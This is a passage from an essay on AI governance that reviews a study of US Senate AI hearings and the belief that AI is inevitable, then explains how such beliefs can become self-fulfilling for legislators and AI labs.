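### What senators thought possible

What is politically realistic depends partly on what politicians believe. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, before the wave of agent launches. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony by theme. Three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it are serving the nation's values.

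Few of the speakers Leach quotes explicitly called AI inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" because anyone could obtain the algorithms. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Altman did not make the claim directly, but Leach finds it implicit in the choice he described, which did not include leaving AI unbuilt. The options were to release it gradually so that people can adjust, or to build it in secret and release it all at once.

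Dally's remark is true of algorithms that are already public, but that does not mean that nobody can control the next generation of models, which companies train on enormous numbers of expensive chips. A company can still hold back an agent it has not released.

The clearest sign that such beliefs affected policy is a remark by Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. At a hearing in July 2023, he said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the three witnesses that day, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to treat the pause these experts had asked for as impossible.

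His own explanation fits conditional necessity better. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and hardly anyone to enforce the law. That describes companies that race because nobody restrains them, and a senator can help change that. He still wanted regulation, and two months later he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop the most advanced models. Altman had suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing. The belief seems to have ended discussion of a pause but not of licensing.

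Leach also notices that industry witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that heavy regulation would stunt it. These claims are consistent if the witnesses meant that AI will be developed somewhere and that regulation determines where. But a witness who means this should say that American rules could push the industry abroad, a claim senators can check.

The study has limits as evidence. Leach chose the quotations to illustrate themes and did not count how often each theme came up, so they don't show how many speakers thought AI inevitable. The share of witnesses from industry is also unclear, because Leach counts 21 people who testified but elsewhere puts industry representatives at ten of sixteen. Most importantly, Leach does not compare these hearings with similar ones in which nobody talked of inevitability. Senators who disliked a pause for other reasons, such as fear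 of China, might have called it impossible because that was easier than arguing against it.

### How a belief can bring about what it predicts

Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, named this process the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his best-known example, a bank is sound, but if enough depositors believe that it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail, which seems to prove them right.

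The same thing can happen to a law. Suppose that 60 senators would like to limit agents, which is enough to pass a bill. Each of them gains 4 by backing a bill that passes, and loses 1, in wasted effort and angry donors, by backing one that fails. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance that the bill will pass, a senator should back it when

4p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 20%. If all 60 think the chance is 10%, none of them backs the bill and it fails. If all 60 think it is 30%, they all back it and it passes. The senators have the same preferences in both cases, and in both cases the outcome seems to confirm what they expected. A respected chairman who says that something isn't going to happen may be enough to move the others from one case to the other.

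Labs can trap themselves in a similar way. In the assurance game, a lab holds back only if it is fairly confident that its rival will, so a lab that thinks agents are inevitable will launch even if it would prefer that nobody did. The next lab sees that launch and comes to believe the same. Managers who take the outcome for granted also have no reason to propose an agreement, and rivals who never receive a proposal will assume that nobody wanted an agreement.

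However, belief alone could not have produced the agents. A shared belief can affect whether companies launch and whether legislators act, but it cannot make a weak model reliable. Many people in 2023 were sure that AutoGPT was the future, and it still failed. Predictions can also lead people to resist the predicted outcome. The employees who signed the July statement organized against the race because they feared where it was heading.

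If the labs stay on their current course because of what they believe about their rivals, visible acts of restraint should matter beyond their direct effects, because each one makes other labs expect more restraint. Anthropic's six-week delay barely slows AI development, and publishing a loss curve doesn't commit a lab to anything. But OpenAI published its curve in November and Anthropic published its own within two weeks, although labs rarely share such data. That gives any lab that had assumed its rivals would never cooperate a small reason to reconsider.
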